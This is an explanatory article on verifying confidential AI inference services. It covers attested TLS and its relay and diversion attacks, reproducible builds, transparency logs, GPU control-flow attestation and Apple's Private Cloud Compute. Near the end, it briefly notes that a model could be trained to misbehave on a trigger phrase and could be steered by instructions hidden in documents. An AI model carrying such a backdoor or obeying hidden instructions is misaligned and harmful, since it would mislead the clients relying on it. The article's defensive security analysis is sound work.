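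An ordinary certificate would show the hospital that the server belongs to its cloud provider. The evidence that replaces it describes the server's software but doesn't show who owns the machine. Sardar (2025) reported that both protocols protected the integrity of the evidence, but neither authenticated the server or tied the evidence to any of the connection's secrets. The version of RA-TLS he tested also failed to guarantee that the evidence was fresh.

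An attacker can use this gap for a diversion attack, which redirects the hospital's connection to a different machine. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) states that the attacker must control the network and have the attestation key of one machine, anywhere in the world. With that key, the attacker can sign a false report that lists approved software, and the hospital has no certificate that would reveal the wrong server. These conditions are hard to meet, but researchers have extracted such keys from real processors.

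Keeping the ordinary certificate as well as the evidence makes an attack by an outsider harder. However, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid certificate and valid evidence aren't enough if they come from different endpoints. The certificate also gives little protection against the provider. A provider that had extracted a key from one of its own machines could divert the records to that machine and still show its own certificate.

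*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation whose premises rule out physical attacks. This would stop an outsider from diverting the hospital to a machine in a garage, but the hospital would have to trust the organisation's physical security. Some reports identify the chip, so the hospital could also accept only reports from particular chips. Participants in the standards work have asked how a client would obtain a reliable list of chip identifiers, and the question remains open.

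### Relay attacks and seven ways to bind a report

In a relay attack, the evidence comes from a genuine machine, but the client's encrypted connection ends at the attacker. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) studied relay attacks on attestation that takes place during the handshake. They had already fixed the diversion attack in the version of the protocol they studied, so that any remaining problem would be a separate one.

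Their test compares the connection on which the machine issued the evidence with the one on which the client accepted it. In simplified notation:

client accepts(e, a) and server issues(e, b) ⇒ a = b

Here e is the evidence, a is a secret from the client's connection, and b is the matching secret from the genuine machine's connection. In the example with small numbers, a is 12 and b is 19, so the condition fails. Sardar and colleagues applied the test to three secrets, which they call binding levels:

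- Level 1 is the shared secret gˣʸ.
- Level 2 is the client's handshake key, which also depends on the complete ClientHello and ServerHello.
- Level 3 is the client's application key, which protects the patient records.

Sardar and his colleagues tested seven combinations of values that a server could put in the free space of its report. The table combines the systems they named with the binding levels that Sardar (2026) reported in August in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*. Binding at a higher level implies binding at the lower ones. The "early exporter" in the table is a value computed from the client's first message.

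| Contents of the free space | Systems and drafts named | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's private AI service, before a revision | None |
| Client's attestation nonce | None | None |
| Early exporter | None | 1 |
| Server's public key | None | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None | 1 |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's revised design | None |
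| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of the TLS-a draft | 1 |

None of the seven reached level 3. In March, Sardar had reported that every method on a slightly different list, including two that used the early exporter, failed even at level 1, so the August results are somewhat more favorable to using that value. Sardar and colleagues also proposed their own design, which changes the CertificateVerify message and reaches level 2.

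Level 3 is difficult because of the order of the handshake. The server sends its evidence with its certificate, and the application key depends on the messages up to the server's Finished, including that evidence. The server would therefore need the key to write the evidence, but it can't compute the key until the evidence exists.

### What an attacker needs

The headline result, that all seven methods fail, covers attacks of very different difficulty.

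If the report contains only a nonce, an attacker can relay a genuine machine's report without stealing a key. The report doesn't identify the key at the other end of the connection, so the attacker can use its own key there.

If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign its handshake with the hospital. As long as that key stays in the protected machine, the attacker cannot produce a valid signature, and the hospital closes the connection. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) acknowledges that methods using the server's public key rely on the private key staying secret, but argues that attestation adds little security if one leaked key defeats it.

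| Attack | What the attacker needs, besides control of the network |
|---|---|
| Relay, with only a nonce in the report | A genuine machine that will answer |
| Relay, with the server's public key in the report | A genuine machine that will answer, and its private TLS key |
| Diversion | The attestation key of any one machine that the client's verifier accepts |

A TLS key typically belongs to software in the virtual machine, which can create a new one at any time. The attestation key signs reports, and the processor's manufacturer vouches for it. An attacker who steals the TLS key can misuse a real report, but one with the attestation key can forge reports.

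SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that none of the seven methods prevented relay attacks, but does not mention that the attacks require a leaked key. A reader could wrongly conclude that anyone on the network can impersonate a server running Contrast or Cocos AI.

### CVE-2026-33697

The best-known flaw in this group is CVE-2026-33697, which affects Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads on confidential virtual machines. *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both AMD and Intel processors. Cocos AI had redesigned its attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the flaw remained, and no patch was available when the entry appeared on 26 March 2026.

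According to NVD, the attacker must first extract the temporary TLS private key. This might involve physical access to the server. It might also involve a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from effects such as timing, or a transient-execution attack, which exploits instructions that a processor runs in advance and then discards.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) stress in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the attack works "even without physical access", which is true because an attacker can carry out some of these extractions with software alone. But the severity score of 7.5 out of 10 assumes local access and a complex attack, according to the scoring details in OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026). The cloud provider can get local access much more easily than a stranger on the internet because it runs the machine, and the provider is the party that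 the hospital wants to guard against.

A bug in the program might also expose the key, or an outside service that supplies the key at startup might keep a copy. The key might also be predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poorly randomised numbers while signalling success, though they don't show that it exposed a TLS key in any real system. An attestation report can't reveal a predictable key, because its signature doesn't guarantee that what the virtual machine puts in the report's free space is sound.

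Several researchers involved in the standards work have reproduced the results, and the security conference ESORICS 2026 accepted the paper. Sardar and colleagues have kept their working exploit private and took no data from real systems. Their evidence shows a weakness in the designs, but they do not report anyone using it against a client.

Their list of published advisories had grown to 14 entries by September 2026, but these are not 14 separate flaws, because the US and European catalogue entries and Cocos AI's first advisory all describe the same one. The highest-scoring entry, for Contrast, concerns security policies that fail to detect some substituted software images, which seems to be a different problem from binding a report to a connection.

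Two of Cocos AI's later advisories, both scored 9.1, describe more basic errors. In one, the verifier for AMD machines could accept evidence whose free space was empty or missing. A hospital's own verifier should reject such a report, because even a correctly designed protocol cannot link the report to the connection without those bytes.

Sardar and colleagues also compare the 7.5 score with lower scores for other attacks on TEEs and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is not very convincing. TEE.fail, which can expose attestation keys, has no score in their table because it has no catalogue entry.

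The suppliers responded at different speeds. The researchers first told a supplier in October 2025, and Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem in February 2026. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype, and the TLS-a draft was withdrawn. In September, Privasys, another supplier, moved two of its software packages to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues then considered only Contrast and Meta's service still vulnerable.

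### How vendors and protocol designers replied

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the findings but rejects the conclusion that confidential computing has failed. He is head of engineering at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software. He argues that the researchers broke one way of tying a report to a connection, and that the processors still isolate memory and sign genuine reports. Sardar's results support him on this point, since the relay attacks use genuine evidence and need no forged hardware signature.

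Van Lare recommends verifying the machine first, giving it a shared secret only if it passes, and using the secret to set up the connection. An impostor without the secret couldn't complete the connection. This is a form of key release and has the same weak point, which is that someone still has to deliver the secret to the right machine. If the sender checks only a nonce, a relay attacker could collect the secret.

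He also overstates the method by claiming that it makes diversion impossible. A diversion attacker has a real attestation key and can sign a report that passes, so the attacker's machine would receive the secret. The method works against an impostor without a real attestation key if the sender encrypts the secret to a key in the report.

Other engineers have questioned the assumption that the TLS key has leaked. At the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, Ionuț Mihalcea, who helped write the rival proposal described below, asked why the analysis considered a leak of that key but not of others. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems objected to the idea that everything is lost once a private key leaks, since the TLS key exchange creates a fresh secret for each connection, which limits the damage. Sardar replied that he didn't deny the other cases, but that they had found an attack in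 the case where the TLS key leaks.

The objection has some force, because every protocol fails if enough keys leak. But it is reasonable to worry about the TLS key, because ordinary software handles it, often on top of a large operating system, and it may stay in use for many connections. A good design should limit what an attacker gains by stealing it.

### Binding evidence to the finished connection

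Sardar and several co-authors propose attestation after the handshake. Their design uses a TLS exporter, a function that derives a new value from the secrets of a finished connection. Both ends can compute the value, but nobody else can. In slides for the IETF (2026), the free space of the report contains

rdata = Hash(pubEK || EKM)

where pubEK is the server's temporary public key and EKM is the exporter value.

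An attacker in the middle has one connection with the hospital and another with the genuine machine, and these have different exporter values. The genuine machine signs a report containing the value from its own connection. The hospital compares that value with the one from its connection, finds a mismatch, and withholds the records. Stealing the temporary TLS key would not fix the mismatch, because the attacker would also have to make the genuine machine sign the exporter value from the hospital's connection.

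Sardar believes this design can reach level 3, but the formal analysis was unfinished when he and Tirumaleswar Reddy presented the design at a meeting in March 2026. Jonathan Hoyland, a researcher at Cloudflare, told the meeting that when a client repeats attestation on a long connection, the underlying mechanism does not prove that two successive reports come from the same device. Sardar expected measurements from a TPM to supply that proof, but his model did not yet cover them in detail.

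A different approach keeps attestation in the handshake. *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) describes extensions that tie both the connection and its authentication key to the attestation. *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125* (Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues) presented an earlier revision, which moved the evidence into the certificate message and separated the binding value from TLS key derivation. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value doesn't include a shared secret and so can't stop a relay. The proposal now adds attestation after the handshake for repeat checks. Sardar and colleagues concede that this addition may prevent relays, but in that case they see no reason to keep attestation in the handshake.

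*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes a third approach, TLSLatch, for services that can't change their TLS software. TLSLatch proves that the server's half of the current key exchange, gʸ, came from the protected environment, while the ordinary certificate still identifies the service. In the example with small numbers, the hospital would learn that 20 did not come from the protected machine, whose value was 10. The server's secret number is used for only one connection, so a thief gains less from it than from a reusable TLS key.

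### The standards work

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) set up a working group called SEAT to agree on a standard. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for evidence that is fresh for each connection and bound to it, and for formal analysis alongside the design. The group must keep ordinary TLS server authentication, which addresses part of the complaint about diversion. It may add extensions to TLS but may not change existing messages or how TLS derives keys. This appears to exclude Sardar's level 2 design, which changes the CertificateVerify message.

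The group has not chosen between attestation during the handshake and after it. At the March meeting, 7 participants had read the latest draft of the in-handshake proposal and 19 had not. The chairs decided that the group should first adopt a document describing the uses and security goals, then compare the protocols against it. The IETF lists the September 2026 version of that document as a working group draft. Both main protocol proposals were revised the same month but are still individual submissions, which the group has not endorsed.

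A provider that offers attested TLS today is therefore using its own design or a draft that may change. The hospital should ask exactly which protocol version the provider uses and which values go into the report's free space. If these include a value from the established connection, the hospital's software should compute that value itself and compare it with the one in the report before sending the first record.

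## Linking a hash to code that someone has inspected

Once the hospital has tied the reports to its connection, it knows the hashes of the software at the other end, but not whether that software logs prompts, sends records to an outside server or has an exploitable flaw. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a provider keeps its program secret and publishes only a reference value, so a client can confirm only that something with that hash is running.

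To learn more, the hospital needs someone to inspect the code. It also needs evidence that the hash in the report came from the inspected code.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that the machine runs. Source code is much easier to review, but the machine measures the binary. With a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and dependencies (the outside libraries that a program needs) gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. An expert can then read the source, rebuild the program, and compare the resulting measurement with the one in the attestation report.

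Ordinary builds often fail this test because they record incidental details such as the date. A mismatched hash doesn't show which detail differed. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments of TEE software. For 88 of them, the source code, the reference measurement or both were missing, so outsiders couldn't attempt the test. Of the other 27, the researchers reproduced seven from public instructions and three more with help from the developers. They did not reproduce the remaining 105 deployments, or 91% of the total. The table shows some of the causes.

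| Project | Why the rebuilt measurement differed | Can outsiders get a match? |
|---|---|---|
| CCF (SGX version) | The binary depended on a folder name on the developers' build server | Yes, once the developers supplied the name |
| Gramine | The instructions named Ubuntu 22.04, but the release came from Debian 11 with particular dependencies | Yes, with details from the developers |
| Nginx-SGX and MongoDB-SGX | Each build puts a new certificate inside the measured program | No |
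| Secret Network (SGX version) | The release depends on a key that the developers keep secret | No |

Better documentation would have fixed many of these failures, but 10 of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed did not prioritise or consider reproducibility. Tools designed for repeatable builds helped. Among non-academic projects, three of the seven that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto succeeded, compared with three of the 57 that specified no build system. These numbers are small, and 95 of the 115 deployments used Intel's older SGX enclaves.

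Only three used TDX, and none passed. In one, the initial memory measurement and one of the four runtime registers matched, but the other three registers did not. The hospital couldn't accept such a result, because the hash of the program that handles its records might be in one of the registers that didn't match.

The client also has to compare the right measurement. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for serving language models on confidential machines, argues that privacy promises are only policy claims until outsiders can rebuild the binary. But MRTD, which covers the virtual firmware, is the only CPU software measurement it names among its working client's checks. A client that checked only MRTD would not notice a changed model server.

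Even a match doesn't rule out a malicious compiler, which would insert the same back door into everyone's copy. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes a test that uses a second, trusted compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the trusted one, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler isn't malicious and its build is reproducible, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler's executable.

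### Code that outsiders can't rebuild

If a provider publishes a binary but not its source, the hospital can still compute the reference value itself and hire experts to analyse the file. If the source is public but the build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using binary analysis tools to compare the source with the binary. Either analysis takes much more skill than comparing hashes, and an analyst can miss a well-hidden function.

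A provider that wants to keep its source code secret can show it to an outside auditor. The auditor's statement should include the measurement of the finished binary, because a statement that names only "version 4.2" lets the provider build something else under that name. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever controls the build can add functions that the source code doesn't contain, so the auditor should also build the program or supervise the build.

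An attested build moves this work into a TEE, which signs a report linking the hash of the source to the hash of the binary. The client doesn't have to rebuild the program but must trust the TEE's hardware (*Kettle*, 2026). *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes another option, a mathematical proof that a particular compiler produced the binary from the source. Imamura considers such proofs too slow for large builds.

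Imamura extends the attested build to audits. A second TEE runs tests on the secret source and signs the results, so the hospital receives three documents:

- The build certificate links source hash *s* to program measurement *m*.
- The audit certificate links source hash *s* to the test results.
- The machine's own report contains program measurement *m*.

If the values of *s* and *m* agree, and both certificates name the same build settings, the running program came from the tested source. The hospital learns this without seeing the source or the binary. It does need to inspect the build and testing software, so that software has to be public.

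Imamura acknowledges that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the hospital should specify in advance which tests it requires. The tests also limit what the results can show. A clean result from fuzzing, which feeds a program random or malformed inputs, shows only that those inputs caused no failure. Imamura's prototype ran a syntax check and a security scanner on Python code in an SGX enclave and produced a signed quote, but did not test the whole chain.

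For GPU firmware, clients mostly rely on the manufacturer's signature. NVIDIA describes itself as both the endorser and the supplier of reference values for its network devices, and it has both roles for its GPUs through its RIM files.

| Method | What the hospital has to trust | Open server software | Closed GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from source | The compiler and whoever reviewed the source | Works if the build is reproducible | Impossible without the source |
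| Analyse a published binary | The analyst's skill | Works, but rebuilding is easier | Difficult, and only for files the manufacturer releases |
| Attested build | The TEE and the build software | Works | Needs the manufacturer's cooperation |
| Outside audit | The auditor, and the link from source to binary | Works | Needs the manufacturer's cooperation |
| Supplier's signature | The supplier | Adds little if the supplier is the party under suspicion | The usual method |

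### How a transparency log works

An audit of one version doesn't stop the provider from giving the hospital another. A transparency log, a public append-only list of software hashes, makes this harder to hide. The hospital's software refuses any version that isn't in the log, so a provider that wants to use a malicious version has to publish that version's hash where others can find it.

The log arranges its entries in a tree. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. The example below uses the same three-digit stand-in for a hash function as the measured boot example.

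| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries A, B, C and D | Hashes of four software versions | 210, 345, 118, 502 |
| AB | 37 × 210 + 345 = 8,115 | 115 |
| CD | 37 × 118 + 502 = 4,868 | 868 |
| Root | 37 × 115 + 868 = 5,123 | 123 |

Suppose the hospital's attestation report contains version C. To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of D (502) and AB (115). The hospital combines its own value for C, 118, with 502 to get 868, then combines 115 with 868 to get 123. This matches the signed root, and the hospital did not have to download A or B.

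The hospital uses each hash in the proof to compute a hash one level up the tree, which covers twice as many entries. Twenty levels cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the full list of hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. If the operator adds two entries, 077 and 431, they combine to give 280, and the new root is 831 (37 × 123 + 280 = 4,831). A hospital that saved the old root, 123, needs only the value 280 to calculate the new root itself. If the operator had also changed entry B from 345 to 346, the new root would be 200, which would not match the hospital's calculation. As in the boot example, the operator could hide the change by inventing a replacement for 280 with this toy arithmetic, but not with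 a real hash function.

These proofs cover only the list, so the software on it may still be malicious. Tinfoil, a provider of confidential AI services, has GitHub build its software and publish the measurements in a log. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the log proves which binary GitHub built but not that the binary matches the public source, so Tinfoil also makes the build reproducible. Someone still has to rebuild and inspect the software in each new entry. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often forget this step because they have already checked that the log behaves correctly.

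*Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a FOSDEM talk on the Sigsum log, considers an attacker who steals a signing key and sends malicious updates to a few targets. The log can't prevent this, but it lets others detect it, though the hospital may already have sent its records by then.

### Showing different logs to different clients

A dishonest log operator could show the hospital a log that includes a malicious version and show auditors one that doesn't. Both logs would have valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither side would notice anything wrong unless they compared roots. Kong (2026) warns in *CTng* that Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

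Witnesses are independent parties that make the comparison for everyone. A witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its signature, called a cosignature, only if the proof is valid. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, clients can require cosignatures from a minimum number of witnesses, called a quorum, before they trust an inclusion proof.

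The size of the quorum determines the minimum number of witnesses who would have to sign both versions of the log. If a client requires N cosignatures from a pool of M witnesses, any two sets of N witnesses share at least 2N − M members. With 15 witnesses and a quorum of 10, at least five would have to sign both versions, which honest witnesses would refuse to do. With a quorum of seven, the operator could show one version to seven witnesses and the other to a different seven, and none of them would see a conflict.

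The witnesses must also be independent of each other. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that trusted custodians run 15 devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but one team, TrustFabric, operates the network and stakes its reputation on it, so a client that counted them as 15 unrelated witnesses would overestimate its protection. Witnesses for everyday use are still scarce. transparency.dev lists working staging witnesses but says the production version is still in preparation, and the network operator IPng is at the same stage, according to its *Certificate Transparency*.

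Bugs in client software can undermine the scheme. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), the log-checking library sigstore-go let clients require evidence from several logs, but it counted entries instead of separate log operators, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement. Version 1.2.0 fixed the flaw.

### Accepting updates

The strictest policy is to accept only one hash. This prevents the provider from changing the software unnoticed, but every update interrupts the service until the hospital approves the new hash. Accepting any version signed by the provider avoids the interruption, but the provider could then sign a malicious version.

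A policy between these extremes could accept a new version if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The provider signed it, and it appears in a log with enough cosignatures.
2. An auditor that the hospital chose has reviewed the changes, rebuilt the program and signed the resulting measurement.
3. The version is no older than the hospital's minimum, and nobody has withdrawn it.

The third condition matters because an old version's signature and log entry remain valid after someone finds a flaw in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who starts a retired, vulnerable version to obtain decryption keys. Key brokers therefore need to remove retired versions from their policies. The minimum must also be strict enough. OpenPcc's client, for example, accepts Intel machines with the status "OutOfDate", which would admit machines that lack important fixes.

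An urgent patch may arrive before the auditor has finished reviewing it. If the hospital refuses the patch, it must either stop using the service or send records to software with a known flaw. If the hospital accepts the patch before the review is done, a dishonest provider could get malicious code through by calling it urgent.

The hospital can reduce this risk by defining an exception in advance. An automated rebuild may take hours, while a full review takes weeks. The hospital could therefore accept an urgent version for seven days if it is in the log and an independent party has reproduced it from public source. The auditor then needs to read only the changes since the last approved version. If the provider keeps its source secret, the hospital has less evidence and may prefer to withhold its most sensitive records until the audit is finished.

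If someone finds a flaw in the TEE that signed the certificate for an attested build or audit, Imamura has the developer repeat the build or audit on a patched machine. If the build isn't reproducible, repeating it may give a different measurement, and the provider must then replace the running program as well.

### What can change after loading

An approved program can behave differently with different settings. A model server might have an option that saves every prompt to disk, and switching it on wouldn't change the binary's hash, so the measurements need to cover the configuration too. Imamura describes one way to do this for containers. The host puts the hash of a policy in a label field of the CPU's report, such as Intel's MRCONFIGID, and a measured program inside the virtual machine starts only the containers that the policy allows. The hospital has to verify that program as well,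 because the label has no effect unless the program enforces the policy.

Programs also load code from outside their own binary, such as shared libraries, which can change while the application's hash stays the same. The file records of Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, suggested earlier for the GPU driver, let a verifier reject library versions with known flaws. Code that a program downloads and runs directly from memory may never appear as a file, so the reviewer has to check whether the program can do this.

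An attacker can also exploit a bug in the approved code without changing the boot measurements. For example, an input longer than the program expects may overwrite the address where the program should continue after finishing a function (the return address) and so redirect the program to other code.

GPU programs, called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), add to the problem because the CPU sends them to the GPU while the service is running, and frameworks such as PyTorch can generate new ones during that time. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) notes that NVIDIA's software doesn't check whether the kernel it launches is the one the programmer intended. The paper also cites research showing that a GPU kernel can be hijacked by overwriting a return address.

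### WarpGuard

Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, propose attesting the path that a program takes as well as the code it starts with. Their system works as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers take a trusted copy of the software and map every permitted jump between blocks of code, both in the CPU program and in each GPU kernel. For each place where the CPU program launches a kernel, they list the permitted kernels and the number of threads each may use. (A thread is one of the many parallel copies of a kernel's work.)
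2. At run time, WarpGuard adds recording code to the CPU program and the kernels.
3. At each launch it records the kernel's hash, the thread settings and the place in the CPU program that requested the launch.
4. A verifier compares the recorded path and launches with the map and the list.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, which would produce far too many records if each thread wrote its own. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose members normally execute the same instruction at the same time. WarpGuard therefore has one thread write a 16-byte record for the whole warp, which cuts the number of records by a factor of up to 32. If the threads take different paths at a branch, each subgroup writes its own record.

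The researchers tested WarpGuard by recreating the return-address attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices. The attack redirected a kernel from a function that adds 1 to one that adds 10. Both functions belonged to the approved kernel, so checking its code would not have revealed the attack. The verifier detected the jump between them because it was not on the map. The researchers did not run the attacks that replace a kernel or change its thread settings, but argued from the design that WarpGuard would catch them.

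The recording slows programs considerably:

| Workload | Recording each function | Recording each block of code |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models, mostly for images | 1.9–6.9 times slower | 15.5–120 times slower |
| SPECaccel benchmarks, average | 26.7 times slower | 39.3 times slower |

Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overhead moderate and acceptable for some devices. It would be very expensive for a hospital renting GPUs, because computing time nearly doubles even in the best AI result, a far larger increase than confidential mode adds to a well-configured service. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code, so tracing hardware in future GPUs could reduce it.

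The prototype collects the CPU program's path but doesn't check it, and a person has to compare the kernel launches with the list by hand. It doesn't cover kernels generated at run time or attacks that inject new code into the GPU. A hijacked kernel could also erase the record of its own jump, because the records are stored in memory that the kernel can access. The prototype identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a fast hash function that offers no protection against deliberate collisions, so a real deployment would need a secure one.

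WarpGuard's security depends on the operating system, the GPU driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software, so the hospital would still have to verify all three through the CPU's report. A program may also leak records without leaving its permitted path, if its programmers wrote the leak into it.

### Which model answered

The hospital may want evidence that the model it chose, and not a cheaper one, wrote its summaries. The program's hash often can't provide this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many different models, so its hash stays the same whichever one it loads. A contract may not help either, because providers' terms typically don't tie the model they bill for to the weights they run, according to the informal survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026).

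In Imamura's solution, the server program hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result in the attestation report or a runtime register. The hospital can trust this hash because it has already verified the program that computed it. If the model is public, the hospital can download the weights and compute the expected hash itself. A compressed copy of the model has different weights and therefore a different hash, so the hospital can detect that substitution too. For a secret model, the expected hash has to come from the model's owner or an auditor.

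Besides the weights, a model's answers depend on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that providers often add and the model reads before the user's text. An instruction to keep every summary under 50 words, for example, could make the model leave out a patient's allergies. The server can measure the system prompt and other settings as it does the weights, and the hospital should ask to read the text behind the hash. A hash doesn't reliably keep a short prompt secret, because an outsider can hash likely guesses until one matches.

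These measurements show what the server loaded, but a server with several models could still send a request to the wrong one. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes that the program in the TEE issue a signed receipt for each request. Each receipt covers processing by a single model, and the draft leaves services that pass a request through several models to a later version. The hospital still has to inspect the program that signs the receipts, because they are only as reliable as that program.

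Mathematical proofs could show which weights produced an answer without relying on a TEE, but they have been slow. According to dcolley, a 2024 system called zkLLM took about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

The summaries may be wrong or unsafe even when the weights match and the prompt is approved. The hash would still match if the model invented a diagnosis, or if its developer had trained it to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. An attested audit can attach a benchmark score to the weights, such as a score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the score covers only the cases in the benchmark. To find out whether the model leaves out allergies, the hospital has to compare its summaries with the patients' records.

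## Judging what private AI services let clients check

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service for AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone, and each promises privacy even from its own staff. A hospital that rents machines can write a verifier and choose an auditor, but someone who asks a phone to summarise a message has to leave both to the phone's software, which often comes from the company that runs the server.

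A client of any private AI service needs to know which hardware decrypts its requests, who checks the attestation reports, and who supplies the reference values. It also needs to know how much of this outsiders can inspect, because it has to take the rest on trust.

Suppose a patient asks their phone to summarise a hospital letter about a diagnosis, and the phone sends the letter to a larger model in the cloud.

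### Apple's original design

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, on servers built around its own chips. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a request works roughly as follows:

1. The phone asks a load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, for a few that are likely to be free.
2. The phone checks each server's certificate, which the server received after passing inspection at the data centre.
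3. It compares each server's attested measurements with the software releases in a public transparency log.
4. It encrypts the letter, then encrypts the key to the public keys of the servers that passed.
5. One of those servers decrypts the letter, sends back a summary and deletes the data.

The private keys stay in each server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Apple says nobody can copy them out of it. The load balancer and the rest of the data centre handle only encrypted text. If someone diverted a request to another machine, that machine couldn't read it.

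Apple also restricts what can happen after the check. Its servers have no remote command line, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and they send out only metrics that Apple specified in advance. They run only code on a list that Apple signed for that server. While a server is running, nothing can add to its list and it can't generate new code. The data disk gets new random encryption keys at each restart, so anything left on it becomes unreadable.

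Outsiders can inspect much of the software behind Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple promised to publish the binaries of every production release, including the operating system, along with the source code of some security-critical parts. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a test environment in which researchers can start a release on a Mac, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify the software to see how it behaves.

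Apple logs the measurements of a release before phones will accept it, but allows itself up to 90 days to publish the binaries. A harmful release could therefore process user data for almost three months while outsiders had only its hash. The delay would slow discovery of the harm, but the log entry would remain as evidence because Apple couldn't remove it without detection. Researchers also have to analyse most of the software as binaries, not source code.

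The patient still has to trust Apple for the chip, the server and the phone that performs the check. To guard against tampering in the supply chain, Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors a second inspection at the data centre. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) reports that the accountants Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over preparing these servers during the year to April 2026. This examination provides evidence about Apple's procedures, which a phone cannot verify itself.

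### Making one user hard to single out

An attacker who broke into one server would want to send this patient's letter there. Apple calls its defence non-targetability, meaning an attacker can't target a chosen user without attempting a broad attack on the whole system, which people are more likely to notice.

A phone's request to Apple's servers first passes through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but can't decrypt the request, while Apple's servers can decrypt the request but receive only the relay's address. An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and Apple's load balancer to direct requests to particular servers based on the phone's address.

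The service must still keep out people who aren't entitled to use it, but an ordinary login would reveal who was asking. Apple and Google use blind signatures instead. An issuer signs a token without ever seeing it, and the phone uses that token to gain access.

In an example with small numbers, the issuer's public values are 33 and 3, and its private value is 7. All results are remainders after division by 33.

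1. The phone chooses the token 5 and a random blinding number, 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7.
2. The issuer checks that the phone is entitled to a token, then signs by raising 7 to the power 7. It returns the remainder, 28.
3. The phone removes the blinding number by multiplying by 17, which has the same effect as dividing by 2, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 476, which leaves 14.
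4. The phone later presents the token, 5, and the signature, 14. The service computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is valid.

This works because (m × rᵉ)ᵈ leaves the same remainder as mᵈ × r, where m is the token, r the blinding number, e the public exponent (3) and d the private one (7). The phone divides by r to get a valid signature on m. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the service sees only 5 and 14. If the phone had picked 4 as its blinding number, the issuer would have seen 23 for the same token. With the numbers used in practice, which are hundreds of digits long, the issuer can't match a token it signed to one that turns up later.

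Apple's phones encrypt each request so that only a small group of servers can decrypt it. In a hypothetical system with 10,000 servers, where each request goes to 50 chosen with equal probability, one compromised server could read about 0.5% of requests. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could include the compromised server in every group. But the load balancer can't identify which requests come from a particular person, so the attacker would have to do this to everyone, and Apple designed the selection so that statistical analysis would reveal such a pattern.

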